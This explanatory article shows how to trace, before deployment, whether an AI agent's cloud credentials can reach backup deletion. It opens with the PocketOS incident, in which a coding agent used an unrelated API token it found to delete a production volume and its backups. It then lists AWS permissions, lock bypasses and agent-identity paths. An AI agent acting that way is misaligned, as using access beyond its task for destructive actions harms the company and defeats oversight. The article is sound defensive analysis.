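# Tracing whether an AI agent's credentials can reach backup deletion

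## Why direct permissions do not show what an agent can delete

Companies that run their systems in the cloud use permissions to control what each person and program may do there. An AI agent that writes code or repairs deployments in the cloud is subject to permissions like any other program. One of the worst things it could do is delete the company's backups, because the company would need them to recover from most of the agent's other mistakes. Analysts can use privilege-path analysis to check in advance whether an agent could do this. They draw identities and permissions as a graph and search it for chains that lead from the agent's credentials to an identity that can delete backups. Tools such as BloodHound automate the search.

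### The PocketOS loss

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and payments, lost its production database when its own coding agent deleted it. The agent was Cursor, a programming assistant, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to the post, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to a service to prove it may make requests, and the agent found one in a file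 unrelated to its task.

Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains, but it also authorised the deletion of volumes, including one that held production data. One call deleted that volume, in nine seconds by Crane's count. He wrote that Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the call deleted them too.

Crane's own text indicates that the loss happened on Friday 24 April. He calls 23 April "the day before our incident" and places the loss on a Friday afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives the 24th. Some reports give Saturday 25 April, which is the day Crane posted. Leib's ABC News story, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), seems to conflate the two days.

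It is harder to establish what PocketOS got back, because the reports changed within days. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, the company was running on a three-month-old backup and was missing every reservation made since. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry marked as AI-generated, covers only that stage and reports that all backups were deleted and significant data was lost. Mahmoud Abdelwahab later wrote in Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered the database and that the customer was back "with all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery in a later post, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes while calling the restore "apparently in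 full". According to Leib, both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that the restore took 30 minutes. That time is counted from when the two men got in touch, well over a day after the deletion. PocketOS therefore probably did get its data back after a weekend without it, though the claim that it recovered "all" of it comes from Railway.

The backups had apparently survived, although the agent's call set off a cascading delete that made them look unavailable in Railway's interface. Abdelwahab describes both backups that a customer configures and offsite "disaster backups" that Railway keeps whatever the customer does. He does not specify which kind supplied the restored data. If it was the offsite kind, PocketOS recovered from copies that it had not counted on and that its own token could not reach.

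Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, making each one "effectively root", the administrator account with full control of a computer. Abdelwahab replied that narrower kinds existed. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment. Separately, third-party apps can act with specific permissions a user has granted. PocketOS's token was the widest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation flow did not make the choice obvious. Crane was wrong that tokens could not be restricted by environment. But the three kinds of token differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab mentions none that restricts which operations a token can perform. A token for managing production domains, even if restricted as tightly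 as Railway allowed, might still have covered the production volume.

Railway had also publicly acknowledged how the deletion call worked. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions in the dashboard. Railway later extended the window to the API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May.

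Crane and Abdelwahab have opposite interests, so the facts they agree on are fairly reliable. Both say that a valid token was on a developer's machine, that the agent found it, and that Railway's system carried out the request as it would have for any script. PocketOS had not given the agent that token for its task, so a reviewer who listed the agent's staging permissions would have missed it. The token also gave more access than its owner believed, and Crane wrote that he would never have stored it had he known.

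Crane also printed a "confession" that the agent wrote when he asked for its reasons. An explanation that a model writes afterwards, on request, is weak evidence of why something happened, and little here depends on it. By Crane's account, the agent already had instructions against destructive operations. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," he concluded. An agent's credentials determine what it can delete, so this can be established before the agent does anything.

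### The vocabulary of cloud identity

At Railway, a single token gave direct access to deletion. In the large clouds, reaching deletion can take more steps because one identity can act as another. The example here uses the terms of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which AWS documents in detail.

A *principal* is an identity that can make requests to a cloud: a user, a role, or a service account that belongs to a program. A user has a password or long-lived keys. AWS's *IAM roles* (IAM stands for Identity and Access Management) defines a *role* as an identity with its own permissions but no fixed owner or long-term credentials. When a principal *assumes* a role to use its permissions, AWS issues the principal *temporary credentials*, which expire after a set time. Users can assume roles, and so can other roles, cloud services and people whom an outside login system has authenticated.

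AWS defines permissions in two kinds of policy. An administrator attaches an *identity policy* to a user, group or role to define what that identity may do. A *resource policy* is attached to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and defines who may do what to it. Within one account, AWS evaluates both together. It checks for a Deny first, and a single Deny in either policy blocks the request. If there is no Deny, one Allow in either policy is enough, and without an Allow AWS refuses the request. A request from one account to another needs an Allow in both the identity policy and the resource policy.

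AWS's *Identity-based policies and resource-based policies* shows with an example why a reader needs to check both kinds of policy. Zhang has no identity policy but has full access to a resource called Z, because Z's own policy grants it. Carlos's identity policy allows him to use Z, but he cannot, because Z's policy denies him access. Someone who read only the identity policies would wrongly conclude that Carlos can use Z and Zhang cannot. A principal's *effective permission* is the access it has after all applicable policies are combined, including any permissions boundary, a policy that caps what an identity policy can grant.

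A *trust policy* is a resource policy, attached to a role, that lists who may assume it. In the cross-account case that AWS describes, the user also needs a policy that permits switching to the role. *Federation* extends role access to people who log in through an outside identity provider, such as a company's staff directory. AWS accepts the login and gives them a role and temporary credentials for it. A *federated link* is any relation in which one system accepts a login or token issued by another as an identity of its own.

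AWS's *Backup vaults* defines a *backup vault* as a container that stores and organises backups. AWS calls a single backup a "recovery point". *Retention* is how long the system keeps a backup before automatically deleting it. Someone who cuts retention from a year to a day can cause backups to be deleted without calling a delete function. This is one reason some systems offer a retention lock, which forbids deletion before a given date.

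A vault can have a resource policy, and AWS gives instructions for one that stops anyone from deleting the backups inside. However, according to AWS's *Access control*, a vault policy governs only requests made through AWS Backup, the central backup service. Some backups, including disk and database snapshots, can also be reached through the disk and database services' own interfaces, which need separate policies. Finding out who may delete a given backup can therefore require checking several policies.

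### Two questions about one backup

A reviewer who has read all those documents correctly can still miss what AWS's example of role chaining, the use of one role to assume another, shows. In the example, User1 can use long-term credentials to assume RoleA, and RoleA can assume RoleB. Suppose, beyond what AWS describes, that the company gives its agent the User1 identity and that only RoleB can delete backups in the company's vault.

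| Principal | May it delete the backup? | Which role may it assume? | Can it become a principal that may? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User1 | No | RoleA | Yes, by way of RoleA |
| RoleA | No | RoleB | Yes, in one step |
| RoleB | Yes | None | It already may |

An access review normally checks which identities have direct permission to delete the backup, as in the second column. Only RoleB does. User1 has no permission to delete anything, and neither does RoleA, the only role User1 can assume directly. For an agent, the relevant result is in the last column, which includes permissions gained by assuming one role after another. User1 can use RoleA's temporary credentials to assume RoleB, and then delete the backup.

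A Deny in User1's policy that forbids deleting backups would not prevent deletion through RoleB. A user who assumes a role temporarily gives up their own permissions and takes on the role's, so AWS checks the delete request against RoleB's policies, not User1's. A Deny that stopped User1 from assuming RoleA would work. A Deny on the vault that covers RoleB would also block requests made through AWS Backup, as long as the agent cannot reach an identity that can rewrite the vault's policy.

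Session time limits do little to prevent deletion. AWS allows role sessions of up to twelve hours and caps chained sessions at one hour, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

### The isolation claim

The example is small enough to read off a table. A company with thousands of roles needs definitions that a program can apply.

An *edge* is a link in the graph from one node to another, where holding the first lets a principal act as, or control, the second. User1 to RoleA and RoleA to RoleB are both edges. A *privilege path* is a chain of edges that gives a starting principal a permission nobody granted it directly. The *starting set*, S, contains all the identities and credentials the agent can use at the outset, often several at once. The *target set*, T, contains all the actions that would delete a backup, make it unusable or shorten its retention. The *reachable set*, R(S), contains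 every principal and permission obtainable from S by following edges. The search for R(S) starts with S, adds whatever the edges lead to until it finds nothing new, and then adds the effective permissions of every principal collected.

A company that wants to let an agent loose in its cloud would like the following to be true: no action in the target set is obtainable from the starting set. In symbols,

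R(S) ∩ T = ∅

The isolation claim is that no principal reachable from the starting set S can delete backups. In the example, S is {User1}, and the reachable principals are User1, RoleA and RoleB. RoleB can delete backups, so the claim is false. If RoleB's trust in RoleA is removed, only User1 and RoleA are reachable, and neither can delete anything, so the claim becomes true. If temporary credentials for RoleB are then left in a file that the agent can read, RoleB joins S, and the claim is false until those credentials expire, even though no policy has changed.

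That last variant is close to what happened at PocketOS. The agent assumed no role, and the path had no edges. The starting set Crane had in mind contained what the agent needed for staging, but the actual set also contained the domain token. Even a perfect search from the set Crane had in mind would have found no path. A search from the actual set would also have found none if the analyst had recorded the token's permissions as Crane understood them.

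A defender can refute the isolation claim with one real path, checked link by link, but supporting the claim requires S, T and the edges all to be complete. At PocketOS, the target set would also have been easy to get wrong. The agent deleted a volume without calling any function for deleting backups, so an analyst who had collected only the operations with "backup" in their names would have left out the one it used.

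## Which actions delete a backup or shorten its retention

An analyst building the target set T does better to start from the backups than to search the provider's list of permissions for names that contain "delete" and "backup". For each backup, the analyst notes which service stores it, in which vault or bucket, in which account and under which encryption key, then lists the operations that could destroy it or prevent a restore. The provider's permission reference gives the permission each operation requires. A name search will miss many of these permissions, as at PocketOS. In Amazon S3, AWS's file-storage service, a permission whose name begins with "Put" controls automatic deletion. In AWS's database service, a general permission to modify a database is enough to wipe its automated backups.

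AWS notes in its reference for AWS Backup that a permission usually has the same name as an operation, but that one permission can cover several operations and some operations need several permissions. For example, according to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3*, removing a bucket's lifecycle rules requires `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration`, the same permission as adding them. AWS also gives each permission an access level. An analyst can set aside the permissions labelled "Read" or "List", but someone has to check the rest by hand because the labels don't separate deleting backups from other changes. `backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint`, which permits the deletion of backups, has the same "Write" label as the permission to update a report plan.

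The actions in T can affect a backup in five ways: deleting it, shortening its lifetime, weakening the lock or access policy that protects it, destroying the encryption key or account it depends on, or stopping new backups so that the old ones expire without replacement. The table sorts AWS's main permissions this way. RDS is AWS's managed database service, EC2 provides virtual machines and their disks, and KMS (Key Management Service) holds encryption keys.

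| Effect | AWS Backup | S3 | Databases, disks, keys, accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the copy | `backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint` | `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` | `rds:DeleteDBSnapshot`, `rds:DeleteDBInstanceAutomatedBackup`, `rds:DeleteDBInstance`, `ec2:DeleteSnapshot` |
| Shortens its lifetime | `backup:UpdateRecoveryPointLifecycle` | `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration` | `rds:ModifyDBInstance` |
| Weakens its lock or access policy | `backup:DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration`, `backup:PutBackupVaultLockConfiguration`, `backup:DeleteBackupVaultAccessPolicy`, `backup:PutBackupVaultAccessPolicy`, `backup:CancelLegalHold` | `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention`, `s3:PutObjectLegalHold`, `s3:PutBucketPolicy`, `s3:DeleteBucketPolicy` | `rds:ModifyDBInstance` |
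| Destroys the key or account | | | `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion`, `organizations:CloseAccount` |
| Stops new backups | `backup:DeleteBackupPlan`, `backup:UpdateBackupPlan`, `backup:DeleteBackupSelection`, `backup:UpdateRegionSettings` | `s3:PutReplicationConfiguration` | `rds:ModifyDBInstance`, `kms:PutKeyPolicy` |

### Deleting a copy or making it expire

Deleting a backup in AWS Backup requires the `backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint` permission. `backup:DeleteBackupVault` alone can't delete backups, because AWS deletes only empty vaults.

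Disk snapshots have their own delete permission, `ec2:DeleteSnapshot`. AWS states that EC2 cannot delete snapshots that AWS Backup manages, so it can be used only on snapshots made outside AWS Backup. However, a principal with `ec2:DisableImage` can disable a managed machine image, the template from which EC2 restores a virtual machine, even if the backup is in a locked vault. Nobody can then restore from the image until someone enables it again. T includes actions that make a backup unusable, so `ec2:DisableImage` belongs in it, perhaps with a note that the damage is reversible.

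S3 stores files as *objects* in *buckets*, and a bucket with versioning switched on keeps the old versions of each object. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that an ordinary delete request in such a bucket adds a marker that hides the object and leaves the older versions in place. A request must name a particular version to destroy it, and that requires the `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` permission. `s3:DeleteObject` can therefore destroy backups only in an unversioned bucket, so the analyst has to check the bucket's settings before deciding whether that permission belongs in T.

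A principal can also get backups deleted without holding a delete permission, by changing how long the service keeps them. In AWS Backup, `backup:UpdateRecoveryPointLifecycle` lets a principal change the retention period of an existing backup. In S3, `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration` lets a principal write a rule that makes S3 delete old versions automatically after a day.

### Backups that go with the database

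PocketOS's agent appeared to delete a volume's backups when it deleted the volume, and deleting a database in AWS's RDS can also delete its backups. RDS makes automated backups, and users can take manual snapshots as well. Unless whoever deletes the database chooses to retain the automated backups, RDS deletes the ones in the same region and the customer cannot recover them, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. Manual snapshots survive, and so do automated backups that RDS has replicated to another region.

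If a request to delete an RDS instance doesn't specify whether to keep the automated backups, they are removed immediately by default, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. AWS says the default is the same for database clusters, unless an AWS Backup policy sets a point-in-time restore rule. However, an AWS support article says that RDS keeps an instance's automated backups for the configured retention period after a deletion, and doesn't mention that the user has to request this. The article may cover only cases where the user chose to retain them. The API reference describes what the call does, so an analyst should follow it and put `rds:DeleteDBInstance` in T.

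Retaining automated backups when an RDS database is deleted only postpones their loss. RDS makes no new backups after the deletion, and the existing ones still expire on their original schedule. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* therefore recommends taking a final snapshot, which does not expire on that schedule.

RDS also has a deletion protection setting, which blocks the deletion of a database and is on by default for databases created in AWS's web console. Anyone with the `rds:ModifyDBInstance` permission can turn it off without an outage. That permission is also dangerous by itself, because it lets a principal disable automated backups, and AWS warns that disabling them deletes all the existing ones. AWS strongly discourages this but says people might want to do it while loading large amounts of data. A coding agent could plausibly do it for that reason during a data migration, using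 a permission that nobody had connected with backups.

### Keys and accounts

An encrypted backup is useless without its key. AWS KMS deletes a key after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default), and after that nobody can recover the data. A user can cancel the deletion at any time during the wait. But the key cannot encrypt or decrypt while deletion is pending, so a company that needed to restore an affected backup during that time would first have to notice the problem and cancel the deletion.

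AWS logs when a key is scheduled for deletion, and a customer can also set an alarm for attempts to use the key during the waiting period. That alarm should work well for a key that nightly backups use. If the key protects an archive that nobody touches for months, the alarm would probably not go off, and the log entry would be the only warning.

The key that encrypts an AWS backup depends on what was backed up, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. AWS encrypts some backups, including those of S3 buckets, with the key of the vault that holds them. Backups of disks and RDS databases use the key of the original disk or database, if it was encrypted at all. Deleting a production database's key would therefore destroy both the database and its snapshots, even though the key has no visible connection to the backup system. KMS does not record which data a key has encrypted, so an analyst cannot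 start from a key and look up what depends on it.

Copying a backup to another account or region helps because AWS Backup encrypts most such copies with the destination vault's key. AWS also does not let anyone schedule the deletion of a key in another account. To destroy the copy's key, an agent would first need an identity in the backup account, which it could get by assuming a role there, for example.

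AWS also offers a stronger vault, the *logically air-gapped vault*, which has an automatic lock that nobody can lift. By default, AWS encrypts the vault's contents with a key that AWS owns and customers cannot delete. But in November 2025, AWS began to let customers use their own keys for these vaults (AWS, 2025). Doing so puts `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion` back into T for that vault, because the lock protects the stored backup but does not stop anyone from deleting the key.

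Closing the account that holds the backups also deletes them, but more slowly. AWS suspends a closed account for 90 days with its backups intact. If nobody reopens it in that time, AWS deletes the contents of its backup vaults, even if they are locked. In AWS Organizations, `organizations:CloseAccount` lets a principal in the management account close member accounts. Few agents should be able to use this permission, but an analyst who relies on vault locks has to include it in the trace because locks don't prevent this deletion.

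### Stopping new backups

If a company keeps each daily backup for 30 days and new backups stop, it will have none left after 30 days, even if nobody deletes any. In AWS Backup, a *backup plan* sets the schedule and retention, and a *selection* assigns resources to the plan. Deleting either one stops the backups it covers. `backup:UpdateRegionSettings` can also stop backups, because it controls which resource types AWS Backup is switched on for in a region.

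Some less obvious actions stop new backups from being made. The role that makes the backups needs access to the encryption key, and a principal with `kms:PutKeyPolicy` can remove that access. According to AWS, the backup job may then fail, which a company would presumably notice, or finish as "successful" without having backed anything up. A vault lock can also set minimum and maximum retention periods, and AWS Backup then rejects any new backup whose retention period falls outside them. If the plan keeps backups for 35 days and someone adds a lock with a maximum of 30, every new backup to that vault fails. The permission to add a lock therefore belongs in T along with the permission to remove one.

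This damage takes weeks, so a company that checks daily for a fresh backup and sometimes restores one has a good chance of catching it. An analyst could reasonably rank the actions in T by how long the company has to notice them. Deleting a recovery point leaves almost no time, while deleting a key leaves at least a week.

### How a lock changes the graph

AWS Backup offers two modes of vault lock. In both, AWS Backup blocks any attempt to delete a backup or change its lifecycle before its retention period ends, even by the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. In *governance mode*, any user with sufficient permissions can remove the lock. In *compliance mode*, the lock becomes permanent after a *grace time*, and then neither the customer nor AWS can remove it while the vault contains backups.

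For the search, write d for the permission `backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint` and u for `backup:DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration`, both on the vault in question. If no other policy intervenes, an agent with starting set S can delete a backup when:

- no lock: d ∈ R(S)
- governance mode: d ∈ R(S) and u ∈ R(S)
- compliance mode, during the grace time: d ∈ R(S) and u ∈ R(S)
- compliance mode, after the grace time: never, until the backup's retention period ends

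A lock that privileged users can lift adds one more permission to the path, while a lock that nobody can lift removes the deletion edge until a known date. Under governance mode, d and u can belong to different principals. If the agent can assume one role that removes locks and another that deletes backups, it can use them in that order. A search for a single role with both permissions would miss this path.

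S3's Object Lock has the same two modes but a different mechanism. In governance mode the lock stays in place, and a user with `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` overrides it in the delete request itself, so one principal needs both the bypass and delete permissions at the same time. If separate roles hold them, the agent cannot delete the object by switching between the two, unless the role with the bypass permission can first shorten the retention period. Without that exception, an analyst who pools all the permissions in R(S) would report a path that does not exist. A user with both permissions can also bypass the lock by accident when deleting a protected object in the AWS web console, because the console adds the required bypass header by default.

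In compliance mode, a principal with `backup:DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration` can still remove the vault lock during the grace time. The customer sets the grace time when creating the lock, and it can be anything from 3 to 36,500 days (about a century). AWS reports the vault as `Locked: true` both during and after the grace time, so a script that reads only that field could record a vault as permanently locked when the lock will remain removable for years. The field to check is `LockDate`, which gives the end of the grace time.

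Even a permanent lock protects a backup only for that backup's own retention period. If the lock sets no minimum, someone who can edit the backup plan can set new backups to be kept for one day, and the lock will protect them only that long. S3 has a similar gap, because a retention period set on an individual object overrides the bucket's default, though a company can enforce limits in the bucket's policy. S3 also has *legal holds*, which have no end date and block deletion until someone removes them. Anyone with `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` can remove one, so a legal hold can be weaker than a compliance lock.

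A vault policy that denies deletion works much like a governance lock. To get past it, an agent also needs `backup:DeleteBackupVaultAccessPolicy` to remove the policy or `backup:PutBackupVaultAccessPolicy` to replace it. AWS also lets administrators make a permission conditional on a resource's tags, so a company might let a cleanup role delete only backups tagged "test". Anyone who can add that tag to other backups with `backup:TagResource` can then let the cleanup role delete those too.

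Despite the advantages of permanent locks, companies also use other kinds, mainly because a permanent lock makes mistakes permanent too. AWS warns that a backup with its retention set to "Always" in a vault under compliance mode will stay there forever, and the customer will keep paying for it. For a company about to give an agent broad access, I expect a compliance lock with a modest minimum retention to be worth that risk on at least one copy of its important data.

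### The equivalents in Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft and Google offer similar protections, but their defaults differ from AWS's. Azure stores backups in Recovery Services vaults and the newer Backup vaults, which cover different types of data. Both have *soft delete*, which keeps a deleted backup recoverable for a limited period. The deletion edge still exists, but following it does not destroy the backup until that period ends. Google's Backup and DR Service has backup vaults with an *enforced minimum retention*, a period during which nobody can delete a backup in the vault.

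| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where central backups live | AWS Backup vaults | Recovery Services vaults and Backup vaults | Backup and DR Service backup vaults |
| Protection that privileged users can lift | Vault lock in governance mode | Soft delete that is not "always-on"; immutability that is enabled but not locked | Enforced minimum retention before anyone locks it |
| Protection that nobody can lift early | Vault lock in compliance mode, after the grace time | Always-on soft delete; locked immutability | Locked minimum retention |
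| Delay before a key is gone | 7 to 30 days, 30 by default | 7 to 90 days in Key Vault, guaranteed only with purge protection | 30 days by default |

The Azure and Google columns describe only the general design. Before building T for either cloud, an analyst needs to get the permission names and current limits from Microsoft's and Google's references and check how each service treats backups made before a setting changed.

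### Why "administrator" is the wrong target

A path to an administrator is the wrong target when tracing access to backup deletion, although many searches use it on the theory that an administrator can do anything. Such a search can miss a principal that has almost no other access but holds a single permission that lets it destroy backups. It can also find paths that may not lead to deletion, because even the root user cannot delete a backup early once the grace time of a compliance lock has passed.

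The names of Azure's built-in roles are a poor guide to whether they allow backup deletion. Backup Contributor can delete backups, although it falls well short of an administrator because it cannot grant access or delete a Recovery Services vault. Backup Operator sounds at least as powerful but cannot delete backup data. A search for administrator roles would therefore miss Backup Contributor, as would a search for names containing "operator".

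Routine maintenance on AWS can create roles of this kind. Expired backups sometimes get stuck in the vault, and AWS advises giving the IAM role involved permission to view and delete recovery points. The sample policy covers vaults in every region and account and isn't limited to the stuck backups. It may not work as printed, because it names vaults as the resource, while AWS's permission reference lists recovery points as the resource for `backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint`. An administrator who found that it didn't work might well widen it to cover everything. The maintenance role could then delete any unlocked backup in the company's account, and so could any principal that can assume the role.

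## Which identities an agent can act as

The search starts from a set S of the identities the agent can act as. S includes the agent's own entry in the cloud's list of principals. The agent may also act through the machine it runs on, the person using it, the tools it calls, the other agents it can trigger and the secrets it can read.

### The agent's own credentials and its machine

A coding agent on a laptop usually has whatever credentials the developer chose for it. In its 2026 guidance on agents, AWS explains that the developer names a credential profile in a configuration file, often choosing their own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. The analyst therefore needs to read that file on each machine, because the role an agent uses may differ from the one company rules specify.

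Agents that run in the cloud can have their own identities. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a kind of identity that programs don't share by default and nobody can impersonate, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it. This makes it harder for anyone else to act as the agent, but it doesn't reduce what the agent itself can reach. If the company deletes the agent and deploys it again, the agent gets a new identity, even if its name and code are the same. The old identity's permissions remain as inactive grants and the new identity starts without them, so the analyst has to redo this part of S after each replacement.

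A hosted agent can also use the role of its machine or container. AWS's hosting service for agents, Bedrock AgentCore, runs each agent under an *execution role*, whose permissions apply to everything the agent does. The agent's code can request a narrower session for a particular tool by attaching a *session policy*, which can only remove permissions. The code makes this request using the execution role, though. If the agent can run its own commands in the same environment, it can probably skip the narrower session, so S should contain the whole execution role.

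Sometimes the cloud provider chooses the machine's identity, and the customer may not know what it can do. In *Double Agents*, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a test agent on Vertex AI, Google's AI platform, and had it request the credentials of the machine it ran on. It received the credentials of a *service agent*, an account that Google manages so that one of its services can use a customer's resources. These credentials let the researchers read every storage bucket in the customer's project. The storage permissions they list only allow reading, so they had not found a way to delete backups. But any credentials stored in those buckets would have belonged in S.

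Google has since changed the deployment process and recommends that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) also reported in *Double Agent* that default settings in two parts of Vertex AI let low-privileged users gain the higher privileges of service agents.

### The user's permissions or a fixed identity

Some agents act with the permissions of the person using them, so the service receiving a request checks what that person may do. Other agents act with a *fixed identity*, which stays the same whoever is using them. It may be the agent's own identity or that of the person who built it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) similarly distinguishes authority that a user delegates to an agent from authority issued to the agent's own identity.

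By default, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, lets an agent's tools use either the end user's credentials or those of the *maker*, the person who built the agent. Microsoft warns that when an agent uses the maker's credentials, an end user may be able to do things that only the maker's account permits.

Suppose that a maker's account can delete backups and that the maker has given the agent a tool that can do so. Whether a request to delete one succeeds depends on how the agent signs in:

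| Who starts the agent | Agent uses the user's permissions | Agent uses the maker's identity |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with no access to backups | Refused | Backup deleted |
| A backup administrator | Backup deleted | Backup deleted |
| A schedule, with no user present | Fails, because nobody can sign in | Backup deleted |

An ordinary access review would miss the case in the right-hand column. A reviewer who checks the employee finds no permission to delete backups. The maker has that permission but needs it for their job, and the list of people allowed to use the agent contains only employees who should be on it. Yet the employee can have a backup deleted because the agent signs in as the maker, which neither person's permissions show.

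Using the user's permissions fixes the access review but doesn't necessarily make S small. In the second row, a backup administrator lends the agent the ability to delete backups for as long as the session lasts. To trace the agent before deployment, an analyst has to include everyone who might use it:

S = F ∪ ⋃ P(u), for every user u who may invoke the agent

F contains the identities and credentials available to the agent regardless of who is using it, and P(u) contains those it gains from user u. A company can easily shrink the set of identities the agent can act as by not letting backup administrators use it from their privileged accounts.

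Companies can't always avoid fixed identities. Microsoft warns that if an administrator blocks maker credentials in Copilot Studio, agents that run on a schedule or in the background will fail, because each tool call then needs a live user to sign in. These agents also tend to run unattended. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites industry guidance that each agent should have a dedicated identity with a specific scope. For an unattended agent, that seems much safer than using its maker's credentials, because the maker's permissions will usually cover far more than the agent's task.

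### Tools and other agents

Many agents reach other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to call tools. An *MCP server* is a program that offers the tools, holds the credentials they need and carries out the requests. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the systems behind the server receive only the server's identity, so they can't identify which agent made the request.

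That is a problem if the server doesn't check who is calling either. Huang and colleagues analysed 6,137 MCP servers with a program that traced whether each sensitive operation required authorisation from the caller. In 2,846 of them (46.4%), authorisation was missing, or the server saved it and reused it for later calls. An employee who signs in to such a server for one agent may be signing in for every agent that can reach it. Most MCP servers presumably have nothing to do with backups, but S should include the identity behind every server the agent can reach, even if somebody else set the server up.

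The analyst can record less than the server's full permissions if the server limits what callers may ask for. For example, if a server's credential can delete backups but its only tool lists them, an agent that can do nothing except call that tool can't delete anything through the server. That no longer holds if one of the tools runs commands or passes on arbitrary requests. AWS warns that agents with a command line can bypass MCP servers and call its services directly. A server on a developer's laptop often takes its credentials from files or variables that the agent can also read, in which case the list of tools doesn't limit the agent.

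An agent can also use another agent's permissions by invoking it. Unit 42 found that the default roles created by AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore let any agent invoke any other agent in the same account. The roles also let an agent run code in any of the account's *code interpreters*, which are environments that execute code under their own roles. An agent with no backup permissions could therefore run code in an interpreter whose role has them.

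Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the default roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* now points users of the toolkit to a newer one. Agents launched earlier may still have the old roles, so an analyst should check the roles themselves rather than rely on the current documentation.

The reachable set R(S) is the same whether the analyst puts these identities in S or draws them as nodes one edge away from the agent, as long as none are left out.

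### How BloodHound models Microsoft's agents

SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, announced an extension in July 2026 that adds Microsoft's agents to the graph in BloodHound Enterprise, its commercial version. The claims about it come from two SpecterOps executives, so they are a vendor's account of its own product. The extension is still in preview, according to Kohler's *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026).

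*Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes an edge, `AZAgent_ActsAs`, that shows the identity an agent uses when it acts. In the paper's example, a low-privileged employee can invoke a Copilot Studio agent, the agent uses its maker's credentials, and the maker has access to sensitive resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The graph joins these facts into one path from the employee to the resources, and this path does not depend on the employee's own Azure permissions.

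Shamir also describes two variations that matter for backups. In the first, someone with permission to edit an agent can change its instructions or tools while it keeps using another person's credentials, so permission to edit the agent can give someone more power than permission to use it. In the second, the maker requires no login, so anyone with the link can make the agent act with the maker's identity. Different teams might approve the public link and the use of the maker's credentials without knowing about each other's decisions.

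The extension creates an `AZAgent_ActsAs` edge only when it can confirm that the agent does not act on behalf of its user. This avoids false paths, but a missing edge doesn't show that an agent safely uses its users' permissions. The extension may have been unable to confirm the agent's sign-in method.

#### Blueprints

The extension also covers agent identities in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. Companies create these from a *blueprint*, which defines a type of agent and holds the credentials for every agent identity made from it. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each *tenant*, an organisation's own Entra directory, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026). Nobody can add a credential to an individual agent identity, so a program acts as one by exchanging the blueprint's credential for that identity's token.

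Whoever holds the blueprint's credential can therefore act as any agent identity under it. If an agent's own program holds the credential, S contains every sibling identity, including any that can delete backups. S contains only the agent's own identity if the hosting platform keeps the credential and gives the agent only a finished token. BloodHound links a blueprint to its agent identities, and each identity to its *service principal*, Entra's record of a program's identity. The path can then continue into Azure along BloodHound's existing edges.

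According to Datadog, if a company uses a blueprint that a supplier published, whoever controls the blueprint in the supplier's tenant can act as the agent identities in the company's tenant. Datadog also says that a blueprint can pass permissions down to its agent identities. Entra doesn't display these permissions on the identities that inherit them, so someone who reviewed only an agent identity's own page would miss them.

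Microsoft does not let companies give agent identities some of the most powerful Entra roles, such as Global Administrator. According to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), other privileged roles remain available, including Windows 365 Administrator, which can manage security groups. If a company grants backup permissions through an ordinary security group, an agent with that role might be able to gain them.

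#### Power Automate flows

Copilot Studio agents can also start *flows*, automated sequences of steps in Microsoft's Power Automate. A flow uses saved logins, which Microsoft calls *connections*, and can start further flows that use other connections. After one or two of these handoffs, there may be no service checking the original user's permissions. The extension models the flows an agent uses, any further flows they start, and the connections they all depend on.

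Shamir says that SpecterOps chose to leave out relations that it cannot yet collect and check reliably:

- who shares a connection
- access from a connection to the identity behind it
- who has "run-only" access to a flow, meaning permission to start it without editing it
- several relations inside Azure AI Foundry, another Microsoft platform for building agents

The extension covers Foundry projects and account-wide roles. Support for Foundry agents, their identities, the connections and roles within a project, and the links from one agent to another is still in development.

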